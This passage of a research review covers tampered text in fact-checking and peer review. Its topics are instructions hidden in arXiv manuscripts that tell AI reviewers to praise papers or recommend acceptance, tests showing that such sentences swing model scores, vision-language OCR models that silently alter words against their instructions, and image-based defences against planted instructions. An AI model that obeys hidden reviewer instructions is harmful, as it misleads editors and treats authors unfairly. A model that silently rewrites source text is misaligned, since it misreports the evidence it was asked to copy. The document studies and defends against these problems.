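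The perfect detection rate is less informative because Murray found many of the real documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the program's list. The second step could miss an instruction in unfamiliar words or a hidden false statement that contained no instruction. The ICML organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint confirmed none in the published versions. The papers' authors may have removed them before publication, or the program may have missed them.

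Some of the test documents used a manipulated font that drew every character as a blank. The characters in such a file can all be ordinary Latin letters, so checking their code points would find nothing wrong. Comparing the text in the file with what appears on the page still reveals the manipulation.

On a 2021 laptop, the program took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper, or about 62 hours for all 3,257. A conference could easily do that before sending papers out for review.

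### Instructions for AI reviewers

The best-documented cases of hidden text come from peer review. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2026). Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three listed strengths to praise and minor weaknesses to mention.

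The same search found nothing on four other preprint servers. The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only known wording, and authors can remove an instruction after the review.

One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin objects that a real trap would not favour the author, whereas these instructions consistently did. Murray found one manuscript with a real trap, an instruction for AI reviewers to include the phrase "methodically considered" so that the authors could recognise a machine-written review. PhantomLint would flag either kind because it detects hidden text but cannot determine why it was hidden.

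To measure the effect of such a sentence, Keuper had ten language models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, another machine-learning conference, and put a sentence of praise or condemnation in front of each paper. Without the added sentence, GPT-5-mini gave 54% of the papers a score in favour of acceptance. That share rose to 100% with the praise and fell to 0% with the condemnation. Human reviewers had given such scores 43% of the time. A few models hardly reacted, but most of those also failed to follow the scoring rules.

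These were 2025 models, and the effect depends on the task. In Lin's trial, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. Hidden text also almost never worked on Chen and colleagues' search agents. Even so, keeping the hidden sentence from reaching the model is safer than relying on the model to ignore it.

Conferences and publishers have responded mainly with rules. Keuper notes that ICLR 2026 explicitly forbids manipulative hidden instructions. In July 2025, Elsevier and Cell Press prohibited AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Among the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited AI use in peer review, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance.

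Forbidding reviewers to use AI does not solve the problem when the conference itself uses it. Since its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has added an unscored AI-generated review to the human reviews of every paper, so a model reads every manuscript even if no human reviewer uses AI. Lin recommends that submission systems screen manuscripts automatically, and considers comparing the file text with OCR text a suitable test.

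Lin also suggests that journals hide a harmless instruction of their own, which would make an AI-written review contain certain homoglyphs. Journals could then search for these characters in the reviews they receive. This would conflict with defences that clean up homoglyphs, since they would also erase the journal's mark.

### Reading or guessing

All these uses assume that OCR reproduces what is on the page. Traditional OCR programs do so fairly literally, because they recognise shapes and make little use of patterns in language. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which generate text from an image much as a chatbot generates a reply. They use patterns in language to read smudged letters, but this can also lead them to replace a clear but unlikely word with a likely one, and the output gives no sign of the change.

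Vision-language models can read poor scans more accurately than traditional OCR programs. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 systems on 175 microfilmed pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship. On the median page, the best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, got 1.72% of the characters wrong, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, the best traditional program, and 11.86% for Tesseract.

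The vision-language models also changed the text of the documents. The standard prompt included instructions to preserve the spelling and not to invent missing text, but some models still corrected spelling mistakes, and did so inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelled "avejas" but not "permamentes". Models also added text that was not on the page and substituted words that changed the meaning. A wrong name may affect only a few characters, so a transcription with a low error rate can still contain one. In an archive that people use to investigate human-rights abuses, that error may matter more than many punctuation errors.

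*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) used clear images, which makes its test more relevant to text that a program has drawn itself. The researchers altered about 5% of the characters on 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean, then had 15 systems extract the text. The prompt for the general vision-language models did not say how to handle misspelled words. The table shows some results for English pages on which the researchers shuffled the inner letters of some words.

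| System | Type | Errors on shuffled words | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Errors on other words, compared with the clean page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | traditional | 0.69% | 0% | 0.57% (clean: 0.40%) |
| docTR | traditional | 0.80% | 0% | 0.68% (clean: 0.57%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general vision-language | 0.60% | 0% | 0.41% (clean: 0.35%) |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | vision-language for OCR | 1.15% | 16% | 0.93% (clean: 0.37%) |
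| GPT-5.4-mini | general vision-language | 3.37% | 24% | 2.45% (clean: 0.73%) |
| olmOCR-2-7B | vision-language for OCR | 4.81% | 59% | 3.76% (clean: 0.42%) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | general vision-language | 10.40% | 46% | 7.89% (clean: 1.34%) |

The percentages in the fourth column are shares of the errors, so silent correction was rarer than they might suggest. GPT-5.4-mini restored roughly 0.8% of all the shuffled words and InternVL3.5-4B about 4.8%. Gemini-3-Flash restored none in English, so silent correction is not inevitable in a vision-language model. Gemini-3-Flash was less reliable in Korean, where altered letters raised its word error rate by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the kind of change.

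The last column shows that shuffling some words also led most of the vision-language models to misread unaltered words. For olmOCR-2-7B, the error rate on these words was about nine times as high as on the clean page. A reviewer who sees a garbled word in a passage therefore cannot assume that the software copied the rest correctly.

Lee and colleagues then asked one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read single highlighted words. It restored the original in 4.9% of cases when they had shuffled the letters, in 6.0% when they had swapped letters for similar-looking ones, and in none when they had replaced the letters at random. Among the shuffled words, it restored up to 10% of those with four to six letters and none with eight or more. The model tended to correct a word when its internal representation of the altered version stayed close to that of the original, so it is most likely to correct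 small changes to short words.

The guess can also be wrong. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model designed to compress a page into few visual tokens. The model turned the invented name "Squeaker" into "Square", and a shuffled version of "repeated" into "expected". In a sentence of evidence, either change would look like the source's own wording.

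Liang and colleagues also replaced whole pages with random letters, so that a model could not guess the text from context. In DeepSeek-OCR's most compressed mode, precision fell from 88.0% on ordinary text to 19.8%. In a mode with more visual tokens, it fell from 97.9% to 61.7%. The precision of PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional program, fell by only 4.9 percentage points, to 89.5%.

*MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) reports that the gap in vision-language models' accuracy between meaningful and scrambled text also widens as image resolution drops. It cautions against attributing the whole gap to guessing, since scrambled text is unfamiliar to a model in other ways.

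The same caution applies to a study of old Greek and Arabic books. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in printed text and compared five vision-language models with two traditional programs. In Greek, the alterations raised the median character error rate by 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points for the vision-language models and by 2.8 to 6.1 for the traditional programs. The pattern was similar in Arabic. The researchers also compared one model's predictions with and without the image. Some of its wrong words were likely even without the image, which is good evidence of guessing. A second model showed the opposite pattern, so it seems to have misread the image.

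More direct evidence comes from changing how much a model relies on language. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a training method that restores some of the language ability a small vision-language model has lost. The model trained this way misread 11 of 50 nonsense words, including "PEAEC", which it read as "peace". A version that relied less on language misread 4. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reported that models could read meaningful words in photographs but failed when meaningless ones replaced them.

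Adding a language model after the OCR step carries the same risk. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* reports a test on a medieval English court roll in which Gemini's corrections reduced the errors in a 161-word case from 24 to 10.

In 2026, the project's medievalists nevertheless warned that the corrected text might mislead researchers where the raw text would not. A reader can at least see from a misspelled word that something is wrong. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that correcting the output without access to the image improved it for four of seven systems in Greek but made it worse for six of seven in Arabic.

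### Choosing OCR for evidence

When a fact-checking system draws the text itself, the image is clean and the letters are as large as the designer wants, so the main advantage of vision-language models, coping with poor scans, matters little. Lee and colleagues recommend traditional OCR, or a carefully chosen specialised model, wherever users need a literal copy. The system also still has the encoded text, so if the OCR software replaces an unusual name with a common one, comparing its output with the encoded text will reveal the error.

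A screenshot or a scanned court record has no encoded text to compare with the OCR output. A vision-language model may recover more of the text than Tesseract would, but the reviewer then needs to see the image beside the transcription, especially to check names, dates and figures.

It is less clear how well the newer systems would restore text with homoglyphs. Lee and colleagues tested similar-looking letters that a careful reader could tell apart, as in "stsndord" for "standard". A word with a true homoglyph looks normal, so a model that favours likely words should read it as it looks. Homoglyphs in common words should therefore be fairly easy to restore, while those in rare names most need testing.

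## Language models that read text as images

Abdelnabi and Fritz also suggested skipping the transcription and giving the picture of the text directly to a language model. Pixel-based language models, which are built for this purpose, have no tokenizer or input vocabulary, so a foreign character can't cause a word to be split into the wrong fragments.

### From a sentence to patches

Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modelling with Pixels*, describe PIXEL, an early model of this kind. It processes a text in four steps:

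1. A renderer draws the text as a single line, 16 pixels high and up to 8,464 pixels wide.
2. The program cuts this strip into as many as 529 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches. A cut can go through the middle of a letter.
3. With three colour values per pixel, a patch is a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies the list by a matrix it has learned and adds a code for the patch's position. The result, an embedding, replaces the one that an ordinary model looks up for each token.
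4. A transformer, the type of network that BERT also uses, relates the embeddings to one another.

To train PIXEL, Rust and colleagues hid a quarter of the patches, in runs of up to six, and had the model redraw the missing pixels. For tasks such as classification, they then replaced the part that redraws pixels with a layer that outputs a label, and continued training on labelled examples.

If x_i stands for the pixels of patch i, E for the learned matrix and p_i for the position code, the embedding is

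e_i = E x_i + p_i.

When an attack changes the pixels from x_i to x_i′, the embedding changes by E(x_i′ − x_i). If the surname "Lindstrom" contains a Cyrillic о that the font draws exactly like a Latin o, then x_i′ = x_i, so the embedding and everything the model computes afterwards stay the same.

A tokenizer doesn't account for how similar two words look. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) gives an example in which a tokenizer stores "really" as one token but splits "real1y", with a digit 1 for the second l, into five.

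Many look-alikes differ from the original character by a few pixels. Some are also slightly wider, which shifts the letters after them and changes later patches. The effect of these changes depends on what the model has learned to ignore, so it has to be measured by experiment.

### Early results

Salesky and colleagues changed only the input side of a translation model, which still produces its translation in ordinary tokens. Their program renders a sentence as a greyscale image, slides a window along it, and turns each overlapping slice into an embedding.

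Researchers replaced Cyrillic letters in Russian sentences with Latin look-alikes to test a translation model that reads text as images. The visual model lost almost no quality, even when they replaced every letter that had a look-alike on their list, while the ordinary model's BLEU score fell towards zero. In one sentence, a speaker says he will talk about a technology. The visual model translated the altered version correctly, but the ordinary model produced "I'm going to put my mouth in the dam of ecsta chhallogi".

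The visual translator also handled scrambled spelling better than the ordinary model, scoring 25.9 BLEU against 1.9 on German text with rearranged letters. Its advantage shrank when many words contained digits in place of letters, as in "h4nche" for the French "hanche". People read "4" as "a" mostly by convention, and the shapes are not very similar.

PIXEL extended the idea from translation to general language tasks. Rust and colleagues compared it with BERT, which was trained on nearly the same texts, on two tasks with altered spelling. One was part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. On clean English text, BERT was right 97.2% of the time and PIXEL 96.7%. When look-alike characters replaced letters, BERT's accuracy dropped to 38% while PIXEL's stayed above 92%. Most other spelling changes, such as typing errors and missing vowels, had little effect on either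 model.

The second task, textual entailment, is closer to fact-checking and used sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset. Both models lost accuracy when the spelling changed. PIXEL lost less when there were many changes, but its lead varied with the type of change.

For both tests, Rust and colleagues also put the altered spelling into the labelled training examples, and they caution that PIXEL's robustness may depend on this. A fact-checking system would be trained on such spelling only if its developers had anticipated the attack. The results also come from a single training run per model.

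### Models that can write

PIXEL can label text but cannot generate it, because it outputs only labels and redrawn pixels. Two later models can generate text, each in a different way.

In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) draw each word or word fragment in its own image, 50 pixels wide and 20 high, and shrink the letters of longer words to fit. Each image corresponds to one token, so the model can take images as input and still predict the next token in the usual way, producing ordinary text.

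Yang and colleagues tested a pixel-based language model and an ordinary one on LAMBADA, a set of English passages, and replaced a growing share of the characters. The ordinary model's perplexity rose from 269 on clean text to 18,581 with 10% of the characters replaced and 79,457 with 50%. The pixel-based model's perplexity rose from 139 to 185 and 485 with the same shares replaced.

These figures probably overstate the method's robustness, because the researchers assumed that an altered text splits into the same pieces as the clean one. A homoglyph normally changes the split, so the model would receive several pictures of fragments instead of one picture of "Lindstrom". Yang and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

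*MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes image patches as input and draws the next patches as output, without using tokens. The largest version has 477 million parameters and was trained on web pages in eight languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

Drawing readable text was difficult because, when several continuations are plausible, the safest prediction for each pixel is their average, which produces a blur. The researchers added a second training stage that rewards the model for drawing patches that look real and match the correct text. This raised the largest model's average accuracy on LAMBADA across five languages from 7.2% to 15.3%.

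MIXAR's answers are pictures, so the researchers used a vision-language model with 35 billion parameters to read them. They had to hide most of the question from this model because, when given the whole prompt, it sometimes worked out the answer itself instead of reading what MIXAR had drawn.

The researchers compared MIXAR with MGPT-2, a tokenizer-based model they trained on the same web pages. In LAMBADA, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. In bAbI, it reads a very short story about people moving between rooms and answers where one of them is. The researchers replaced letters at random with look-alikes from the Unicode Consortium's list. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

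| Characters replaced | LAMBADA, MGPT-2 | LAMBADA, MIXAR (477M) | bAbI, MGPT-2 | bAbI, MIXAR (477M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.2 | 13.4 | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| 1% | 24.6 | 12.6 | 36.2 | 34.6 |
| 5% | 15.6 | 13.2 | 24.2 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 7.2 | 9.6 | 14.0 | 18.6 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| 40% | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

MIXAR loses accuracy more slowly than MGPT-2 but starts lower, so it overtakes MGPT-2 only somewhere between 5% and 10%, when neither model is much use. On translated versions of bAbI, a program that always named the most frequent room would score 18.8%. MIXAR is almost four times as large as MGPT-2. A 116-million-parameter version of MIXAR, about the same size as MGPT-2, was roughly level with it at 10% and ahead at 20%.

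Boucher and colleagues' attacks made at most five changes per text, which is 5% of a 100-character sentence. But their program searched for the places where changes would do the most damage, while Hu and colleagues chose places at random. How MIXAR would perform against such a search is unknown.

MIXAR's failure here is odd, because a person can read the altered text without effort. Hu and colleagues show a passage in which they replaced every character that had a suitable look-alike, and it looks nearly the same as before. Yet MIXAR was almost always wrong with only half the characters replaced. Salesky and colleagues' translator was barely affected by a full replacement. One likely reason for the difference is that many Latin and Cyrillic letters have identical shapes, while the Unicode list also contains rougher matches. These can change enough pixels to cause errors in a small model even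 when the picture looks unchanged to a person.

### A better verdict but no clean text

A model that reads text as images can tolerate a perturbation without removing it from the text. Suppose a fact-checker uses PIXEL as its verifier, and the model correctly finds that the altered sentence about Lindstrom refutes the claim about Murda Beatz. The stored evidence still contains the Cyrillic о. A reviewer can read the sentence, but a search for "Lindstrom" may miss it, and anyone who copies the sentence into another system copies the Cyrillic letter too.

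The reviewer also gets no sign that someone tampered with the page. The better a model tolerates a change, the less its output differs from its output on clean text, so a detector that looks for unusual behaviour has less evidence to use. A system could run an ordinary model alongside the pixel-based one and flag the texts on which they disagree. None of these studies tested this approach, and two models of different quality would also disagree about many clean texts.

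What a reviewer could get beyond the verdict depends on what the model outputs.

| Model | Output | Use for restoring the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visual translator | a translation | shows what the model understood, in another language |
| PIXEL | a label | none |
| Word-by-word renderer | ordinary text | could copy out the sentence if someone trained it to |
| MIXAR | pictures of text | needs a second model to read them |
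| General vision-language model | ordinary text | transcribes on request |

Yang and colleagues tested their model, MIXAR, on predicting text and on judging the sentiment of film reviews, but not on copying text. MIXAR could in principle redraw an altered sentence in clean letters, but it predicts the last word of a passage correctly 13% of the time, so it is a poor choice for restoring evidence.

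### Accuracy, cost and fonts

Pixel-based models have mostly been weaker on clean English text. On GLUE, a set of language tests, PIXEL averaged 74.1 and BERT 80.0. The largest MIXAR reached 73.8 after its second stage of training. Results were closer in translation, where the visual model scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on German (35.1 against 33.6 BLEU) and slightly lower on the other six languages in the main comparison.

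Lower accuracy on clean text matters a great deal when manipulation is rare. On MNLI, the part of GLUE most like fact-checking, BERT was right 84.0% of the time and PIXEL 78.1%. If the same gap applied to the earlier example of 100,000 texts, 100 of them manipulated, replacing BERT with PIXEL would add about 5,900 errors on clean texts and prevent at most 100 on manipulated ones. A pixel-based model would make more sense as a second model for texts that a check of the code points has already flagged.

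Drawing the text takes little time. On a desktop computer, PIXEL's renderer processed 3,944 lines of English per second, while BERT's fast tokenizer processed 4,783 one at a time and 19,129 in a batch. Longer inputs add more computing time than the drawing does. Salesky and colleagues' translator took 1.2 to 3.9 times as long to train as the ordinary one, and about twice as long with the window spacing that usually worked best.

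The accuracy of these models depends on the font. Rust and colleagues retrained PIXEL to judge film reviews in three fonts. It was right 89.6% of the time in the font it had first learned from, 84.2% in a similar font with serifs, and 72.9% in a font that draws each letter as a small object or animal. MIXAR learned from a single main font, and Hu and colleagues report that its performance drops sharply in fonts it has not seen, or when look-alike characters come from such fonts.

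A fact-checking system can manage this problem for encoded text by choosing the font. It should also include its own fonts, because a computer may silently use another font when a character is missing. MIXAR's renderer reports any character outside its fixed set, which could be a useful warning in an English text.

Models that read text as images offer less protection against changes that people can see. The accent marks that Boucher and colleagues used against OCR also caused errors in a translation model that reads text as images. Ordinary Arabic vowel marks, however, had lowered the score of Salesky and colleagues' model by at most 4 BLEU points.

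### Screenshots and general models

General vision-language models, including many current chatbots, can answer questions about a screenshot and transcribe its text. They are far more capable than PIXEL or MIXAR, and a newsroom can use them without training a model. The main concern is that they may understand text less well from an image than from characters.

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, giving each question once as characters and once as an image. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 69.5% with characters to 57.8% with images, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%. In a smaller test with two open models, very small letters and a handwriting font increased the loss, and letters of 32 to 48 points worked best.

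Models often recognise the words in an image but fail to use them. Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, gave models only the passages needed to answer a question. Each model answered once from the image and once from its own transcript of it. Shi then looked only at questions whose answer appeared word for word in a second, separate transcript, which showed that the model had recognised it.

With letters 15 pixels high, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the answer in 84% of cases. It answered 66.4% of those questions correctly when working from its transcript and 55.7% when working from the image. Most of its wrong answers from the image were other names or facts from the same passage. In fact-checking, a model that makes this error could attribute a statement to the wrong person in an article.

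Six open models had gaps of 7 to 14 percentage points. The gap was 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and zero for Gemini 4, though Shi tested these two on only 90 questions. Models that reason before answering did better because they tend to quote the passage in their reasoning. Larger letters also helped. At 24 pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B's gap shrank to 3.8 points, but the image took up 2.6 times as many tokens.

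When the reviewer needs evidence, the practical approach is to have the model transcribe the image first and then answer from the transcript. Transcribing first improves the answers of weaker models and gives the reviewer a text without homoglyphs or invisible characters. The system should still compare the transcript with the encoded text, as with any OCR output.

Developers can also train a general model to rely on images of text. Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *See the Text*, did this with light additional training of existing models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 61.9% reading text as characters and 32.3% reading it as images. The training raised the image score to 52.5%. Averaged over five tests, the retrained model matched the original, but only because it did much better on a sentiment test. It also used 4.43 times fewer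 input tokens and 70.5% less computation. *Reading, Not Thinking*, a 2026 study of seven models, reports a better result from light training, with accuracy from images matching or exceeding accuracy from characters.

Xing and colleagues report that misspellings, altered words and look-alike characters hurt their model much less than they hurt the tokenizer-based version. This is the closest evidence on whether a general model can replace a purpose-built one, but it comes from small models. Shi's tests of GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 used unaltered text, so they don't show how well these models handle look-alike characters in a screenshot.

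Turning text into images can also help protect models against planted instructions. Zhang and colleagues, who use this as a defence, found that it made attacks less successful on all ten models they tested, even when human testers tried to get around it. But the protection weakened when they trained a model on harmless instructions in image form. Xing and colleagues used the same kind of training to improve how well models read text in images, so a model that understands screenshots better may also be easier to manipulate through them.

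The protection is uneven even without such training. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) found that every model it tested became less likely to follow instructions to add something to its answer or change the format, but Qwen3-VL-8B still carried out 78% of the instructions to replace content. False statements and swapped synonyms need no hidden instruction, and a screenshot reproduces them exactly.

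## What human readers notice without help

A careful reviewer may notice a swapped synonym without software, because the new word is visible in the text. A warning is useful only if it helps reviewers notice more than they would by reading alone. Several studies have measured how well people detect manipulated text on their own, mostly using short film and business reviews.

### Changed words

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 original and altered texts, none longer than 50 words. The altered texts came from nine word-substitution attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, that were used to mislead a sentiment classifier.

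The questionnaire began by explaining that a program had altered some texts by replacing words. Each participant then read ten texts one at a time, five of them altered, and judged whether a human had written the text or a computer had altered it.

Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. The 60.33% is a true positive rate, and it means little without the false positive rate of 21.43%, because a reader who suspected every text would catch all the altered ones. For a yes-or-no judgment, the two rates combine into an AUC of

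(1 + 0.603 − 0.214) / 2 ≈ 0.69.

That is better than guessing but well short of RDE's 0.964 on longer restaurant reviews altered by TextFooler.

Half of the texts in this part were altered, so about 74% of the participants' suspicions were correct. If only one text in a thousand were altered and the two rates stayed the same, readers of 100,000 texts would suspect 60 of the 100 altered ones and about 21,400 clean ones, so roughly one suspicion in 360 would be correct. Reviewers who kept finding nothing would probably become less suspicious, but they would then also miss more altered texts.

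When participants suspected that a text had been altered, they also marked the words they thought the program had changed, and they correctly identified 45.28% of the changed words. In another part of the survey, Dyrmishi and colleagues showed participants only altered texts and told them how many words had changed in each. Participants then found 52.38% of the changed words. The attacks had changed up to 40% of the words in a text, so random picks would have found roughly a fifth to a quarter of the changed words. The 52.38% result is well above chance, but these participants already knew that the text was altered and how many words to look for.

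Participants' suspicion depended heavily on whether a text made sense. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the 21.43% rate for original texts. They were mostly reacting to damaged sentences, and had few clues when an attack left the sentence intact.

Some substitutions misled the readers as well as the classifier. Participants assigned the correct sentiment to 88.78% of the originals but only 71.86% of the altered texts. A reviewer could therefore accept an altered sentence and misunderstand it.

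Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are impractical where people check the text. Their results support this for clumsy substitutions in short texts, when readers are alert. Even then, participants mistook almost 40% of the altered texts for ordinary human writing.

### Degrees of suspicion

A reader may be almost certain that someone has altered a text or only slightly uneasy about it, so *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) measured suspicion on a scale. A text is suspicious if a reader who sees only that text thinks a computer may have altered it.

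Imperceptibility is a stricter standard, which comes from research on images. A change is imperceptible if people cannot tell the two versions apart even side by side. Word substitutions cannot meet this standard, but they can still avoid suspicion. In one example, an attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which looks like an ordinary typing error. TextFooler changed "american teen comedies" in the same review to "usa childish comedies", which is harder to explain as a human mistake.

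The article's 2024 preprint, *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Human*, describes ratings of 3,015 sentences from film reviews. The researchers told the raters, who were workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, that a program had altered some of the sentences. A rating of 1 meant the worker was very confident that a human had written the sentence and no computer had altered it, 3 meant uncertain, and 5 meant very confident that a computer had altered it.

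| Sentences | Mean rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Misspelled words | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| Word substitution, Alzantot | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| Word substitution, TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Word substitution, BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |
| All altered | 2.42 | 27% | 71% |

If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, the workers caught 27% of the altered sentences. Tonni and colleagues point out that counting every rating above 1 gives a result closer to that of Dyrmishi and colleagues, but the workers also rated 61% of the originals above 1. Across all thresholds, the rating counts give an AUC of about 0.58, so the workers were only a little better than chance at telling altered sentences from originals.

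It is hard to say why they did worse than Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants, because the texts, the attacks and the question all differed. The two studies also had different results for individual attacks. Participants rated BAE's texts the most suspicious, but in the earlier survey participants suspected them less often than TextFooler's. Tonni and colleagues have no explanation for this.

Readers also disagreed with one another. Three workers rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same rating to only 43. For 23 sentences, one worker chose 1 and another chose 5. One reviewer's suspicion is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tampered with a text.

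Four out of five sentences in this study were altered, although the researchers told workers only that "some" were. In a smaller survey, they told workers that most were altered. The share rated 4 or 5 rose from 27% to 31% for altered sentences and from 17% to 26% for originals. Tonni and colleagues consider the overall pattern unchanged. The gap between altered and original sentences narrowed, but this could be chance, since there were only 151 ratings of originals. Telling people to expect more manipulation didn't clearly make them better at recognising it.

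The researchers then tried to predict the ratings. Their best predictor averaged the outputs of a version of BERT that read the sentence and a second model that used 322 numerical features, including grammar errors, measurements from software detectors, and a suspicion score from GPT-4. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.515, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Tonni and colleagues attribute this moderate result to disagreement among the raters. A reviewer's software could not use this predictor unchanged, because one feature is the share of words the attack changed, which can't be calculated without the original text.

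GPT-4 was better at detecting alterations than at predicting what people would find suspicious, but it also raised false alarms. Unusual human writing can look altered to both people and models. For example, GPT-4 gave a 4 to an unaltered review because the phrase "yawning with admiration" seemed contradictory.

Measures of similarity to the original text barely correlated with suspicion in this study. An attacker could, however, filter candidate texts with a predictor of suspicion. When the researchers did this with TextFooler, raters judged the filtered version more human in 18 of 23 pairs. Readers may therefore notice fewer word swaps in future than they do in today's tests.

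### Changed names, wrong inflections and foreign words

The same researchers noticed that highly suspicious sentences often contained certain oddities. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, examined three of them in customer reviews altered by TextFooler:

- A changed name, as when "china", meaning the country, became "porcelain".
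- A wrong inflection or part of speech, as when "technical" became "technician".
- A foreign word, as when "bill" became the French "lois", meaning "laws".

In this study, workers on Mechanical Turk saw the original and the altered sentence together, with the changed words in colour, and rated how close the two were, from 1 for very close to 5 for very different. The study did not measure whether the altered sentences made them suspicious. The average rating was 2.82 over 1,800 pairs, with averages of 3.12 for the 100 pairs with a changed name, 2.84 for the 598 with a wrong inflection and 2.78 for the 22 with a foreign word.

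Only the effect of changed names was statistically significant, and all three oddities together explained about 0.4% of the variation in ratings. There were too few foreign words to support a conclusion about them. The study suggests that people notice changed names more than the other two oddities when they can compare versions, which a reviewer who sees only the altered text cannot do.

Tonni and colleagues also blocked these three kinds of change in TextFooler and produced new versions of the 449 sentences that workers had rated least close. Ratings improved for 247. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the researchers had selected sentences with extreme ratings from workers who often disagreed.

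### Whole manuscripts

*Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to a real review setting. The researchers altered machine-learning papers to raise the scores that language models gave them, then asked 31 master's and doctoral students to find the changes. The students first saw a clean paper and an altered one, and chose the one they thought was altered. They then received a single altered paper, were told how it had been altered, and looked for the paragraph that contained the change.

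| Perturbation | Chose the altered paper | Found the altered paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words (DeepWordBug) | 62% | 96% |
| Added punctuation (PuncAttack) | 88% | 69% |
| Word substitution (TextFooler) | 63% | 26% |
| Word substitution (BERT-Attack) | 50% | 8% |
| Sentences in a biblical style (StyleAdv) | 73% | 21% |

Students who knew that a paper contained misspellings could nearly always find them. Word substitutions were much harder to find, even for readers who knew what they were looking for. BERT-Attack chooses words that fit the context, and the students did no better than chance at telling papers it had altered from clean ones. One of its substitutions changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which is fluent and technically plausible but means the opposite.

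The study was small, and the students were not the papers' actual reviewers, but its results suggest that the rates from 50-word film reviews are too optimistic for long documents. A peer reviewer reads thousands of words without a clean copy for comparison.

### Changes that leave little or nothing to see

People cannot see a homoglyph if the font draws it exactly like the original character. In *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition*, Tran, Sawaya and colleagues (2019) asked 2,067 internet users in Japan whether each of 18 web addresses was safe, and why. Three were look-alikes that appeared identical to real addresses on the screen, and nobody gave a valid reason for rejecting any of them. Four people (0.19%) gave a valid reason for rejecting a fourth look-alike, which had a nearly identical letter g. For each of seven cruder look-alikes, between 8% and 23% of people gave a valid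 reason.

Between 31% and 63% of participants called the three identical-looking addresses unsafe, but their reasons were wrong or unclear. They also called seven genuine addresses unsafe, at rates from 68% to 94%. As with altered reviews, the correct rejections are unimpressive once the false alarms are counted. The study tested only addresses, but the same limit applies to sentences, because more careful reading cannot reveal a difference that the screen does not show.

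Readers can see a fluent rewrite but may find nothing odd in it. Students in the manuscript study located the altered paragraph only 21% of the time, even though its biblical style was far more conspicuous than Abdelnabi and Fritz's paraphrase about Murda Beatz.

There is little direct evidence on how often people notice fluent rewrites of evidence. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that people find misinformation written by language models harder to identify than human-written misinformation with the same meaning. Recognising a false statement is a different task from recognising an altered one, but in both cases smooth writing removes awkward wording that could have been a clue.

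How much help reviewers need therefore depends on the type of perturbation. They can notice awkward word swaps without software, but only a check of the stored text reveals encoding changes. Fluent rewrites are the hardest to detect, because readers and word-level detectors both find little wrong with them.

### Harmful wording that people see and models miss

People sometimes correctly read a message that software misses. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) hid short harmful messages inside friendly reviews of hotels, films and other products, using layout and formatting, such as highlighting, to make the harmful words stand out. Readers connect these words into a message, but most moderation models receive a sequence of tokens in which those words are scattered among harmless ones.

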